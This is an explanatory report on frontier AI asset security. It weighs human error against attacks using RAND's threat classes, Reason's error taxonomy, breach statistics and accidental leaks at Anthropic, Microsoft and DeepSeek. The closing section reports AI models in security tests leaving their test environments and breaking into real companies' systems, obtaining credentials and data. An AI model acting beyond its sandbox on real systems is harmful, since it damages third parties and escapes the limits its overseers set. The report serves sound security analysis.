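# Human error and the security of frontier AI model weights

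## Assets, attackers and the meaning of human error

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Frontier companies, those whose models match or exceed the most capable of their day, spend heavily to produce them. Competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services would like to obtain both the weights and the research knowledge behind them. One claim is that a company is more likely to lose these assets through ordinary mistakes by its own staff than through a sophisticated attack. Judging that claim requires first settling what counts as a mistake, who the attackers are and what "more likely" means.

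### Model weights

A language model turns its input into numbers and combines them with other numbers, called weights, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output is good. The company then has the trained weights as a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive.

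The research organisation RAND (2024) compared the cost of producing model weights with the cost of using them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and it also required data and expertise that cannot be bought quickly. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and hardware to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and running the model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Newer models have since overtaken these two, but the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it does not depend on the exact figures.

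A thief who copies the weights once has the complete model. They can run it without the developer's monitoring and restrictions or train it further for other purposes, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND counted one definite and one arguable leak of models that were near the frontier at the time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

Companies also need more than one copy of the weights. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection. The training cluster holds them and saves them at intervals. Researchers then work with the trained model, for instance to fine-tune it. The company runs the model for its own staff, and separately for customers on servers that have to stay online. Sometimes another organisation runs it on its own premises. Few of these uses require anyone to read the whole file, since most people only need to send the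 model a question and get an answer. But work on a model tends to produce extra copies, and RAND treats an extra, less secure copy as a separate route of attack.

### Algorithmic insights

The second asset, algorithmic insights, is less tangible. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, defines them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may concern training (a new architecture, a better way to clean data), refining a model after its main training, or running the finished model at lower cost. These insights have considerable value. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year.

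Model weights are stored on servers, whereas an insight such as a training recipe exists at once as code on developers' machines, as an internal document and in its inventors' memories. A thief can copy the code, steal the document or get an engineer to talk. Many staff need the recipe to do their jobs, and outsiders can sometimes work out part of it by watching how the product behaves. An important insight can also be brief. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea as compact as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

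A thief who steals weights gets a working model immediately, but only that model. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A thief who lacks these may still be able to sell the insight to somebody who has them. Some insights stay valuable for years, others for only weeks. The two assets also overlap, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

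### Attackers and defences

RAND grades attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The scale describes operations rather than organisations, because the same state may run a routine operation against one target and a top-priority one against another.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
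| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; or an insider with access and few resources | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
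| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 but only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, even though OC4 brings in the powers of a state. OC3 includes both a gang of ten outsiders and a single employee with a grudge, because RAND judged that stopping either takes a comparable investment.

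Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A system at SL1 can likely thwart OC1, and one at SL4 can likely thwart most OC4 operations, but one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts and on written sources, so they reflect informed judgement rather than measured failure rates. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same attacker classes but set separate security levels, because a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research at level 2.

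The table has no row for weights that are exposed without an attack. If an employee posts the weights on a public website, anyone can download them, and the developer's defences against OC3 or OC4 no longer matter. Smaller mistakes can reduce the skill an attack requires. For example, a password left in public code can let an amateur do what would otherwise have taken a professional team.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

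The standard vocabulary of error comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008) sorts errors by intention. If a person's actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip (the wrong action) or a lapse (a failure of memory). If the actions went as planned but the plan was bad, the error is a mistake, which may come from a poor rule or from not understanding the situation. Violations, in which a person knowingly breaks a rule, are a separate category.

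These invented examples from an AI company show the differences. An engineer who means to upload a small test file to a public site but selects the full set of weights stored next to it makes a slip. One who opens a storage folder to an outside partner for an afternoon and forgets to close it has a lapse. One who notices a password in public code and deletes it from the latest version, not realising that the version history still contains it, makes a mistake. This differs from a slip or lapse because the engineer did everything they intended to do. A researcher who breaks the rules by copying weights to a laptop to work over the weekend commits a violation.

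An action that exposes weights or secrets is human error if the person did not mean to expose them. The engineer who deleted the password acted on purpose but did not mean to expose anything, so this is human error. An employee who sells the weights to a competitor commits theft rather than human error, even if the company was careless in letting it happen.

Human error takes two forms. A sole-cause error exposes the asset with no attacker involved, as when someone publishes the wrong file. An enabling error gives an attacker something to use, such as a password in public code or a login that an employee types into a fake page. A loss that involves an enabling error counts as both error and attack, because removing either would have prevented it. The shares of losses due to error and to attack can therefore add up to more than 100 per cent, and a high share for one does not imply a low share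 for the other.

### Three cases on the boundary

When an attacker enters a server through a software flaw, it is more useful to define human error by what the company's own staff could have done than by how the flaw arose. Nearly every such flaw comes from some programmer's error, so counting those errors would classify almost all hacking as human error. If no patch existed, the staff made no error. If a patch existed and the person responsible forgot to install it, that is an enabling error. If managers knowingly delayed the patch because the server could not go down during a training run, they took a risk, perhaps a sensible one, rather than making an error. Flaws in code that the company wrote itself are harder to classify. They pass the test of intention, but they would far outnumber the other errors in any count, so an honest estimate would list them separately.

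The researcher with the laptop broke a rule to meet a deadline. Reason's scheme separates violations from errors because they need different remedies. More training does little for someone who already knows the rule. Yet the researcher did not mean to lose the weights, and if a thief takes the laptop, the loss counts as an enabling error by the test above. It makes sense to count the case as an error and record that it began as a violation, since the remedy is probably a faster approved way of working or a system that blocks the copy.

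Suppose a storage service makes new folders public by default, and nobody at the company ever checks the settings. It is hard to identify who erred. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, calls this a latent condition, a weakness that designers, builders or managers introduce and that may lie dormant for years until something triggers it. If someone was responsible for reviewing the settings, the omission is that person's error. Otherwise the failure is the organisation's, and it is a "human error" only in the weak sense that humans run organisations.

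### The objection to the term

That last case raises a long-standing objection. Many safety researchers hold that "human error" is a symptom of bad design and explains nothing. Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, traces the idea to studies of American military pilots in the 1940s. Pilots kept confusing the flap and landing-gear handles, which looked and felt alike and sat side by side. According to *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to one handle and a wedge to the other, and such errors virtually disappeared without any retraining of the pilots.

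Dekker's modern case is the crash of ValuJet flight 592, which killed 110 people after oxygen generators caught fire in the hold. Mechanics had loaded the generators without safety caps, and prosecutors brought charges. But the work card required caps only on generators that were not "expended", and the mechanics were removing generators that were "expired", which means something different. No caps were available in Miami either. Dekker argues that investigators choose where to stop in such a chain, because the evidence does not identify one link as the cause.

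Dekker also concludes that counting errors is arbitrary, which bears directly on any claim about error's share of security losses. People use "error" for the cause of a failure, for the failure itself and for any departure from a standard, and the total depends on which they mean. Dekker (2007) adds in *Doctors are more dangerous than gun owners* that such counts uphold an illusion of rationality and control. Read and colleagues report that people commonly blame human failure for between 50 and 90 per cent of accidents, depending on the industry. Such figures are then used, they report, to justify stricter rules, punishment or replacing people with machines, although none of these remedies follows from the figures.

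The objection is right about blame and remedies. If a storage service puts its "share with a colleague" button next to its "make public" button, different engineers will make the same slip, and the page is what needs fixing. So a finding that staff error accounts for most losses would not show that staff are careless or that training is the answer. James Reason, whose categories are used by both Dekker's critics and his allies, agrees with this part of the objection.

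Dekker's objection to counting goes too far. A security team can count open folders and leaked passwords without deciding whose fault they are, and it needs some way to choose between spending on one and on the other. Read and colleagues also accept that "error" is still somewhat useful for describing behaviour that departs from what the person intended. But the objection does mean that the team should count the routes by which assets get out, and ask for each route what change, to a person's habits or to the system, would have closed it.

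### Three meanings of "dominant"

Someone who calls human error the dominant risk may mean that it causes the most incidents, that it accounts for the most expected harm, or that reducing it lowers risk the most for a given amount of money and effort. Expected harm is the chance of each kind of loss multiplied by its severity, added up across all kinds of loss.

Human error's share of incidents can differ from its share of expected harm, and neither share shows where spending would reduce harm most. Reason's chapter on the varieties of error contrasts frequent, minor accidents, such as falls and knocks that keep a worker off work for a few days, with rare, severe ones, such as explosions and toxic releases. A plant can have many minor accidents while most of its danger comes from the severe ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company suffers 20 small leaks a year through staff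 mistakes, each doing one unit of harm, and faces a 5 per cent yearly chance of a weight theft that would do 1,000 units. Mistakes cause nearly all the incidents, but theft accounts for more expected harm, 50 units a year against 20. If a million dollars would either halve the leaks, saving 10 units a year, or cut the chance of theft to 4.5 per cent, saving 5, the company should spend it on preventing mistakes.

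If the theft would itself have begun with a leaked password, its 50 units count under error as well as attack, and a control on passwords might save far more than 10. But an attacker who finds no password may bribe an employee instead, a response known as substitution. The more often this works, the smaller the saving. A hobbyist with a week and $1,000 has few other routes to try, but an intelligence service with a thousand people has many.

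## What breach statistics count as human error

Most published claims about human error and security rest on counts of data breaches. The best-known count is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the nineteenth edition of the American telecommunications company's annual study. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. A reader looking for the share of breaches due to staff mistakes can find either 62 per cent or 8 per cent, and both figures are correct because they measure different things.

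### How the count works

Verizon collects cases from almost a hundred organisations, including incident-response firms, forensic specialists, police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers, and adds its own investigations and publicly known cases. Its analysts code every case in VERIS (the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), a free scheme for recording who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and what happened to it.

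VERIS has seven categories of action: hacking, malware, social (deceiving people), misuse (abusing access that the employer granted), physical, environmental and error. It defines error as "anything done (or left undone) incorrectly or inadvertently". One case can involve several actions. If a criminal phones an employee, persuades them to reveal a password, logs in with it and installs ransomware, the record lists a social action, a hacking action and a malware action. Percentages for actions can therefore add up to well over 100. Software also places each breach in a broader "pattern", such as System Intrusion or Miscellaneous Errors, and the percentages for patterns add up to about 100.

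In this scheme, an incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A breach is an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to someone who should not have it. Of 525 cases of lost or stolen equipment and documents in the 2026 data, only 88 qualified as breaches, perhaps because many owners could not tell whether anyone had read the contents.

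In the Miscellaneous Errors pattern, 1,750 of the 1,757 incidents were breaches. This is probably because organisations seldom report a mistake unless someone outside has seen the data, not because almost every mistake ends in disclosure. If so, a storage folder left open for a month without anyone finding it would not be counted.

### What the 62 per cent contains

The Miscellaneous Errors pattern accounts for 7.7 per cent of the 22,624 breaches in the 2026 data. Privilege Misuse, in which insiders abuse their access, accounts for 766 breaches, or 3.4 per cent. (The edition's cover gives 8 and 3 per cent, which match the counts when rounded, but its text gives "nearly 9%" and "just under 4%".) The 62 per cent figure is for a much wider category, the "human element".

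In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the category covers every breach that could not have happened unless someone in the organisation unintentionally played a part, for instance by answering a phone call, clicking on an email or visiting a website. It excludes automated attacks on software flaws. The security company DomainTools reproduced the report's chart of the category's components, which shows credential abuse in 32 per cent of breaches, social actions in 23 per cent, errors in 14 per cent and malware that a user ran in 7 per cent.

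These add up to 76 per cent, although the human element as a whole came to 60 per cent that year, because some breaches appear under more than one part. If a phishing email yields a password, the breach counts as a social action, and also as credential abuse once the thief logs in. A breach in which a user is tricked by a message into opening an infected attachment appears under both social actions and malware. Verizon notes that errors do not usually overlap with anything else.

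This lack of overlap shows that the analysts seldom record an error as the first step of an attack, so "error" in this dataset means something close to sole-cause error. Breaches that involve an enabling error are mostly counted in the other categories. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), for example, notes that misconfigured systems had been turning up less often in the error data. One possible reason it gives is that criminals were now finding the open systems and stealing from them, in which case the breach is recorded as hacking.

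Credential abuse is the largest part of the human element and the hardest to interpret. The attacker logged in with a valid password, but according to Verizon, it is often unknown where the password came from. The attacker may have phished it, taken it from an infected home computer or bought it after a breach at another company. Only some of these cases involve a mistake by the victim's own staff. The human element also leaves out breaches through a server that someone forgot to patch, even though that is an enabling error. The true share of breaches involving human error could therefore be higher or lower than 62 per cent.

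The category is meant to estimate how many breaches security training might affect, but readers often infer more from it. SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024), from an organisation that sells such training, treats the 2024 figure of 68 per cent as a sign that people are the greatest risk to an organisation. The figure does not show this, because a breach in which an employee was deceived usually also involved an attacker, and often a login page that required only a password.

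Changes in definition have also moved the figure much more than changes in the breaches have. For the year to October 2023, the original formula would have given 76 per cent. Verizon excluded malicious insiders, because training does little to stop an employee who means to steal, and published 68 per cent. A year later it found that it had coded some ransomware cases as extortion, which counts as a social action, even though the criminals had stolen the data by automated means. Correcting this brought the figure for the same year down to 61 per cent, 15 points below what the original formula would have given. The next two editions put the figure at 60 and 62 per cent, a change Verizon considers too small to deserve much analysis.

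Excluding insiders raises a smaller problem, because not all of them are malicious. Convenience was a motive in 60 per cent of the Privilege Misuse breaches of 2026, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work on them at home. These are violations in Reason's sense, but the employee did not mean to leak anything. Verizon's figure for convenience a year earlier was 2 per cent, and the jump is probably due partly to differences in who contributed cases. Counting 60 per cent of all 766 misuse breaches as error would raise error's share only from 7.7 to 9.8 per cent, which matters far less than the number of errors that enabled breaches classed as attacks.

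### The 31 per cent for software flaws

The headline finding of the 2026 edition was that exploiting a software flaw had become the most common way into an organisation, at 31 per cent. The analysts calculated this share after excluding the Error and Misuse breaches, which left about 19,900 breaches. The flaw cases make up about 27 per cent of all breaches. Insurance Journal (2026) reported the figure as 31 per cent of the security incidents that the company analysed, which would mean nearly 10,000 cases instead of about 6,200. The 31 per cent for flaws and the 8 per cent for errors also have different bases, so one cannot conclude from them that flaws cause four times as many breaches.

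The share of breaches that began with credential abuse fell from 22 to 13 per cent in a year, partly because Verizon added pretexting (using an invented story to talk someone into a harmful act) to its list of first steps. Without that addition, the share would have been 16 per cent. Verizon also finds that attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches, a higher share than for exploited flaws.

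It would be tempting to treat the breaches that began with a software flaw as the ones without human error. The figures on patching make that doubtful. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited, and Verizon checked how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with them:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogued flaws fully patched | 38% | 26% |
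| Catalogued flaws not patched at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of catalogued flaws per organisation | 11 | 16 |

Some of this looks like neglect. Among the catalogued flaws with detectable activity, attackers were exploiting nearly half on almost every day of the year, and four-fifths of those had been public since before 2024. A company that lost data through one of these older flaws had ample warning. In other cases the victim could have done nothing in time, because attackers used 29 per cent of the catalogued flaws before anyone disclosed them.

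The analysts blame the volume of work. In a larger set of scanning records, between 60 and 70 per cent of vulnerable systems were still open a week after detection, and this share hardly changed over four years, regardless of the number of flaws. If forgetfulness were the main cause, better procedures and tools should have reduced the share, so its steadiness suggests a limit on how fast organisations can patch. Managers may also have postponed some patches for good reasons, and Verizon allows for this when it reports that many flaws were only partly fixed. The data do not separate forgotten patches from postponed ones, so it is unknown how much of the 27 per cent should count as human error.

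### Why the error share fell

The Miscellaneous Errors pattern fell from a quarter of all breaches to a twelfth over three editions. The table's 2025 number is an estimate based on the published percentage.

| Edition | Breaches | In Miscellaneous Errors | Share | Share in System Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,626 | 2,671 | 25% | 36% |
| 2025 | 12,195 | about 1,460 | 12% | 53% |
| 2026 | 22,624 | 1,750 | 8% | 61% |

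The starting point was unusually high. Several bodies that receive compulsory breach notifications had just begun to contribute data, and there were about five times as many error breaches as the year before. The mix of errors also changed, with ordinary users making 87 per cent of them, up from 20 per cent. More than half of all errors involved sending something to the wrong person. Verizon took this as confirmation that mistakes are more common than press coverage and the case files of incident-response firms suggest. That reading is reasonable, because companies call in forensic teams after ransomware attacks but hardly ever after a misdirected letter.

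In 2025 the number of error breaches dropped again, which Verizon attributed to another change of contributors, "not a miraculous lack of people making mistakes". Errors' share of breaches then fell from 12 to 8 per cent in 2026 because the total number of breaches nearly doubled, while error breaches rose by only about a fifth. System Intrusion, the pattern that contains most ransomware attacks, accounted for about 70 per cent of the added breaches. If System Intrusion breaches had stayed at their 2025 number, errors would have made up about 11 per cent of the 2026 total, almost the same as the year before.

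Ransomware may well have grown, but Verizon's analysts have also changed how they collect data on it. Verizon says that for the 2025 edition they used only a sample of the available ransomware cases, so that these would not overwhelm the rest of the data. For 2026 they expanded their bulk collection of data on extortion campaigns, espionage campaigns and ransomware groups, and Verizon concedes that ransomware might be overrepresented. The ransomware groups' own announcements are also unreliable, because the groups repost old breaches and sometimes invent new ones to impress other criminals. For the typical group, only about 9 per cent of publicised victims could be matched with a payment, which led the analysts to suspect that many entries were fabricated.

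Changes in who contributed data and how it was collected can explain most, perhaps all, of the fall from 25 to 8 per cent. The three editions contain no evidence that staff became more careful.

### Where reporting is compulsory

The law requires organisations to report breaches to regulators, so regulators' figures depend less on who chooses to share data. Australia's Privacy Act requires the businesses and federal agencies it covers to report any breach likely to cause serious harm to the people whose data is exposed. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) received 1,205 notifications in 2025 and attributed 716 of them to malicious or criminal activity, according to its *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* (2026). IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* (2026) reports that 405 of the 670 notifications in the second half of 2025 involved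 attacks and 194, or 29 per cent, involved human error.

That share has changed slowly. OAIC put it at 37 per cent in the third quarter of 2018, the year the scheme began. It was 38 per cent in OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July–December 2020* and 30 per cent in its *Notifiable data breaches report January to June 2024* (2024). The Australian figure barely moved over the two years in which the American one fell from 25 to 8 per cent, which is further reason to distrust the American trend.

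The Australian figures for attacks, errors and system faults add up to 100 per cent, so each breach is assigned a single cause. A breach that began with a deceived employee would normally be counted as an attack. The 29 per cent for error therefore covers only breaches where error was the sole cause. The 2026 figure of 8 per cent measures the same thing, but the Australian figure is nearly four times as high. The Australian figure is probably the better estimate for personal data breaches across a whole economy, because the reporting duty brings in routine cases that a forensic firm would never see.

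Most of these errors are mundane. In figures the law firm Sparke Helmore took from the regulator's dashboard, 44 per cent were emails sent to the wrong recipient, 22 per cent were unintended releases or publications, and 9 per cent were group emails that showed every recipient's address. Many do little damage. In the first half of 2024, 63 per cent of all breaches organisations reported affected 100 people or fewer.

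Even where reporting is compulsory, the share of breaches attributed to human error varies widely with who has to report. Under New South Wales's separate scheme for its public sector, human error accounts for 87 per cent of the 63 breaches that state agencies reported in the second half of 2025, and for 95 per cent of the 20 that local councils reported, according to the Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *MNDB Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026). Older federal data show the same gap. FST Media's *Human error behind 74pc of govt data breaches* reported 74 per cent for government agencies, compared with about 30 per cent for all sectors together. Two likely reasons are that government offices routinely send personal details to members of the public and that extortionists find businesses more profitable.

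The United Kingdom sets a lower threshold for reporting than Australia. Organisations must tell the Information Commissioner's Office about a breach of personal data unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The office sorts the reports into "cyber" and "non-cyber" incidents. Non-cyber incidents, including many misdirected emails, have regularly been the majority. However, the non-cyber total is not a measure of human error, because it includes stolen paperwork and devices and excludes breaches that begin when an employee types a password into a fake page.

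New Zealand's privacy commissioner also attributes most breaches to human error, mainly email mistakes and unauthorised sharing. But the NZ Herald reported that the most common type of serious breach was unauthorised access, which includes phishing and ransomware and can affect thousands of people at once. A low reporting threshold brings in more small mistakes, which raises human error's share of reported breaches but adds little to the total harm.

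### The claims of 95 and 88 per cent

The most popular statistic on the subject is that human error causes 95 per cent of security breaches. It comes from IBM's *Cyber Security Intelligence Index* of 2014, which made the weaker claim that human error was "a contributing factor" in over 95 per cent of the incidents investigated, according to Duo Security's *Human Error Accounts for Over 95 Percent of Security Incidents, Reports IBM*. SC Media's *"Human error" contributes to nearly all cyber incidents, study finds* reported that the incidents were from 2013 and occurred among close to 1,000 clients of IBM's security business.

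By June 2014, Security Magazine's *95% of Successful Security Attacks are the Result of Human Error* had already dropped the qualification and presented human error as the cause rather than a contributing factor. This is a large change. If a burglar gets in through a window that someone forgot to close, the forgetfulness contributed to the burglary but doesn't fully explain it.

IBM also used a broad notion of error. Martin (2014), on the company's security blog, names opening an infected attachment or unsafe link as the most common mistake, followed by missing patches, default or easily guessed passwords, lost laptops and misaddressed emails. An investigator using that list can find a human error in nearly any break-in. Verizon's 2026 data would give a similar result if every exploited software flaw counted as someone's failure to patch, since the share of breaches involving the human element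 could then rise from 62 per cent to as much as 89 per cent. The IBM figure may therefore be a fair description of its own cases. It shows that people's actions feature in almost every breach, which few would dispute, but it does not measure how many breaches better behaviour by staff would have prevented.

The claim of 88 per cent has a weaker basis. People usually credit it to Stanford University and the email-security company Tessian, whose work included a survey of employees about their mistakes. A survey can measure how many employees admit to having sent an email to the wrong person, but measuring the share of breaches such emails cause requires a set of breaches to count. Without one, the 88 per cent figure should carry no weight. Shares near 88 per cent do occur in real data, as in the New South Wales public sector, but there they describe a few dozen notifications from government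 offices.

### Cases that never reach the data

Verizon gives a margin of error of at most 0.9 percentage points for its breach figures. This margin accounts only for random sampling variation, not for breaches that victims never discover or report. Verizon's analysts also acknowledge that their data are more likely to include public cases and less likely to include classified ones.

For anyone interested in trade secrets, the most serious gap in breach statistics is in errors that expose no personal data. Personal data featured in 98 per cent of the error breaches of 2026, though employees presumably send internal documents to the wrong people as often as they send customers' details. Notification laws exist to protect individuals, so a company that accidentally publishes its own source code, research notes or model weights has no duty under them to tell a regulator unless personal data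 goes out with the file. It also has good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Breach statistics will therefore miss most errors that expose such material.

Breach statistics will also miss many thefts. Ransomware gangs announce their victims, and in Verizon's 2025 data these announcements made up 96 per cent of the recorded ways breaches came to light. Spies have strong reason to keep their thefts secret. State-affiliated groups appear in nearly 15 per cent of the 2026 breaches, but the true share could be much higher. Because accidents and espionage are both undercounted, and nobody knows which is undercounted more, the available figures cannot establish what share of lost secrets is due to error.

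Finally, all these shares are based on the number of incidents, not on expected harm. A letter sent to the wrong patient counts as one incident, and so does the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped production for five weeks and cost an estimated £1.9 billion.

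## Accidental publication and misconfigured systems

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had two leaks in March 2026 that breach statistics would probably have missed. Neither involved customer data, and the public knows about them because outsiders found the files. Both were sole-cause errors, since the company's own settings put the material on the open internet.

### The unpublished website files

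Anthropic publishes its blog through a content management system, third-party software that stores a website's text, images and documents. In *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the system made every uploaded file public unless the user changed a setting. As a result, close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on the company's news or research pages were available without a login, and anyone with some technical knowledge could query the system for its contents.

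Most of the files were leftover images, banners and logos. But one was a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, which it described as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. Another contained plans for an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives.

*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, located the material separately. Fortune told Anthropic on 26 March, and the company closed public access the same day. The reporting gives no sign that copies of the whole collection spread further, though the news about Mythos did. Anthropic blamed "human error" in configuring the system and said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

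This looks like what Reason calls a lapse, since someone apparently forgot to change a setting, but the default mattered at least as much. If a system makes every upload public unless staff change a setting, 3,000 uploads give them 3,000 chances to forget, and nothing visibly goes wrong when they do. With the opposite default, forgetting would leave a picture missing from a web page, and somebody would soon complain.

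Nolan lists several earlier leaks of this kind at other technology companies but none at Anthropic. In 2018, Apple revealed the names of forthcoming iPhones through a file on its website. In late 2025, it launched a redesigned App Store site with debugging files still active, which let anyone with a browser read the site's code. Anthropic made a very similar error five days after its own website leak came to light.

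### The source code of Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming assistant that runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry from which developers download software. Before a release, a build tool compresses the program into a form that is hard to read. The tool can also produce a source map, a debugging file that connects the compressed program to the original code. On 31 March 2026, users noticed that version 2.1.88 contained a source map.

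InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* reports that the build tool makes source maps by default and that the packaging rules did not exclude the file. InfoQ also reports that the map pointed to a publicly downloadable archive of the original code in Anthropic's cloud storage. If so, publishing the map would have done less harm if the archive had required a login.

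Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the release process had a few manual steps and staff had not done one of them correctly. DevOps Daily's *Claude Code Source Leaked via npm Source Maps* quotes him as wanting more automation rather than more procedure, with Claude checking the results. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Paz thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, which Anthropic denied. Anthropic's version is in one way more worrying, because it would mean that a release could go through the normal safeguards and still carry the file, although an automatic check of the package's contents would have caught it.

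A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, announced the discovery on X in a post that drew more than 28.8 million views, according to The Hacker News. *Inside Claude Code* reported that developers had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub by the time Anthropic withdrew the package. Within days, one public repository had 82,000 copies.

Anthropic sent copyright notices, and GitHub at first reported acting against a network of 8,100 repositories. Anthropic then narrowed its demand to one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. The counts presumably differ because they cover different repositories at different times. Whichever count is used, Anthropic had no realistic way to get the code back.

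The leak comprised about 512,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. It exposed the "harness", the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a way of remembering earlier work. It did not include model weights, customer data or credentials. Some of the leaked code fits RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight, because a good harness makes the same model more useful. Readers of the code soon published an account of how the harness handles the limit on how much text a model can consider at once.

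They also found that the program could add fake tool descriptions to its requests to spoil the data of any competitor collecting the results for distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Such a defence probably loses much of its value once competitors know to look for it.

Opinions differ on how much the leak harmed Anthropic. The code described features that Anthropic had not released, and its original names, comments and file structure save a competitor a good deal of work. However, one developer quoted by InfoQ argued, with some justification, that anyone who really wanted the code already had it, since every user had the compressed program and could read its prompts. Criminals also exploited the leak by offering malware disguised as copies of the code.

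In February 2025, an early version of Claude Code had exposed its original code in the same way, and Anthropic withdrew it. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) counts the 2026 leak as the second in just over a year, while InfoQ describes it as reportedly the third error of its type. Either way, Anthropic had a clear warning, and whatever it changed in 2025 did not prevent the release of another source map. The fault therefore lies more with the release process than with the person who missed a step in 2026.

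### Earlier exposures at Microsoft and DeepSeek

An older case at Microsoft is closer to how weights might leak, because it began with staff publishing models. The company's AI researchers had put image recognition code on GitHub, with a link for downloading the trained models. The link gave access to the entire storage account instead of one folder, exposing 38 terabytes of private data, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Wiz is a security company that sells tools for finding such exposures.

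The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also gave its users full control when read access would have been enough. An attacker could have replaced the published models with versions containing malicious code, and other researchers would have downloaded them from an official Microsoft page.

Ordinary safeguards failed to close the link. The storage account was private, and it still looked private to an administrator who inspected it, because Microsoft's cloud service kept no central record of such links. The link was set to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October someone extended it to 2051, perhaps because the download had stopped working.

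According to Microsoft (2023), its scanner for secrets exposed in the company's public code had detected the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the link two days later, almost three years after it was first published. Microsoft said the exposure involved no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

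In January 2025, researchers at Wiz took minutes to find a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that was open to the internet without a login. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in readable form. A visitor could have taken full control of the database and perhaps gone further into the company's systems. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz contacted the company. According to Communications of the ACM, anyone from unsophisticated hobbyists (OC1 on RAND's scale) to highly organised groups could have reached the database.

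Outsiders found the Microsoft and DeepSeek exposures and both of Anthropic's. Companies seldom announce exposures that their own staff fix in time, so these cases do not prove that internal checks usually fail. Someone else may also have found the Microsoft link or the DeepSeek database, even though no abuse was reported, because a spy would have copied the contents quietly.

### AI models that left their test environments

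In the summer of 2026, it emerged that AI models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. At Anthropic, the models reached the internet because of a misconfigured setting. At OpenAI, they exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* treats both as avoidable security mistakes, but they call for different remedies.

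In Anthropic's tests, a model had to break into a mock computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models attacked real systems they came across as if those systems were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

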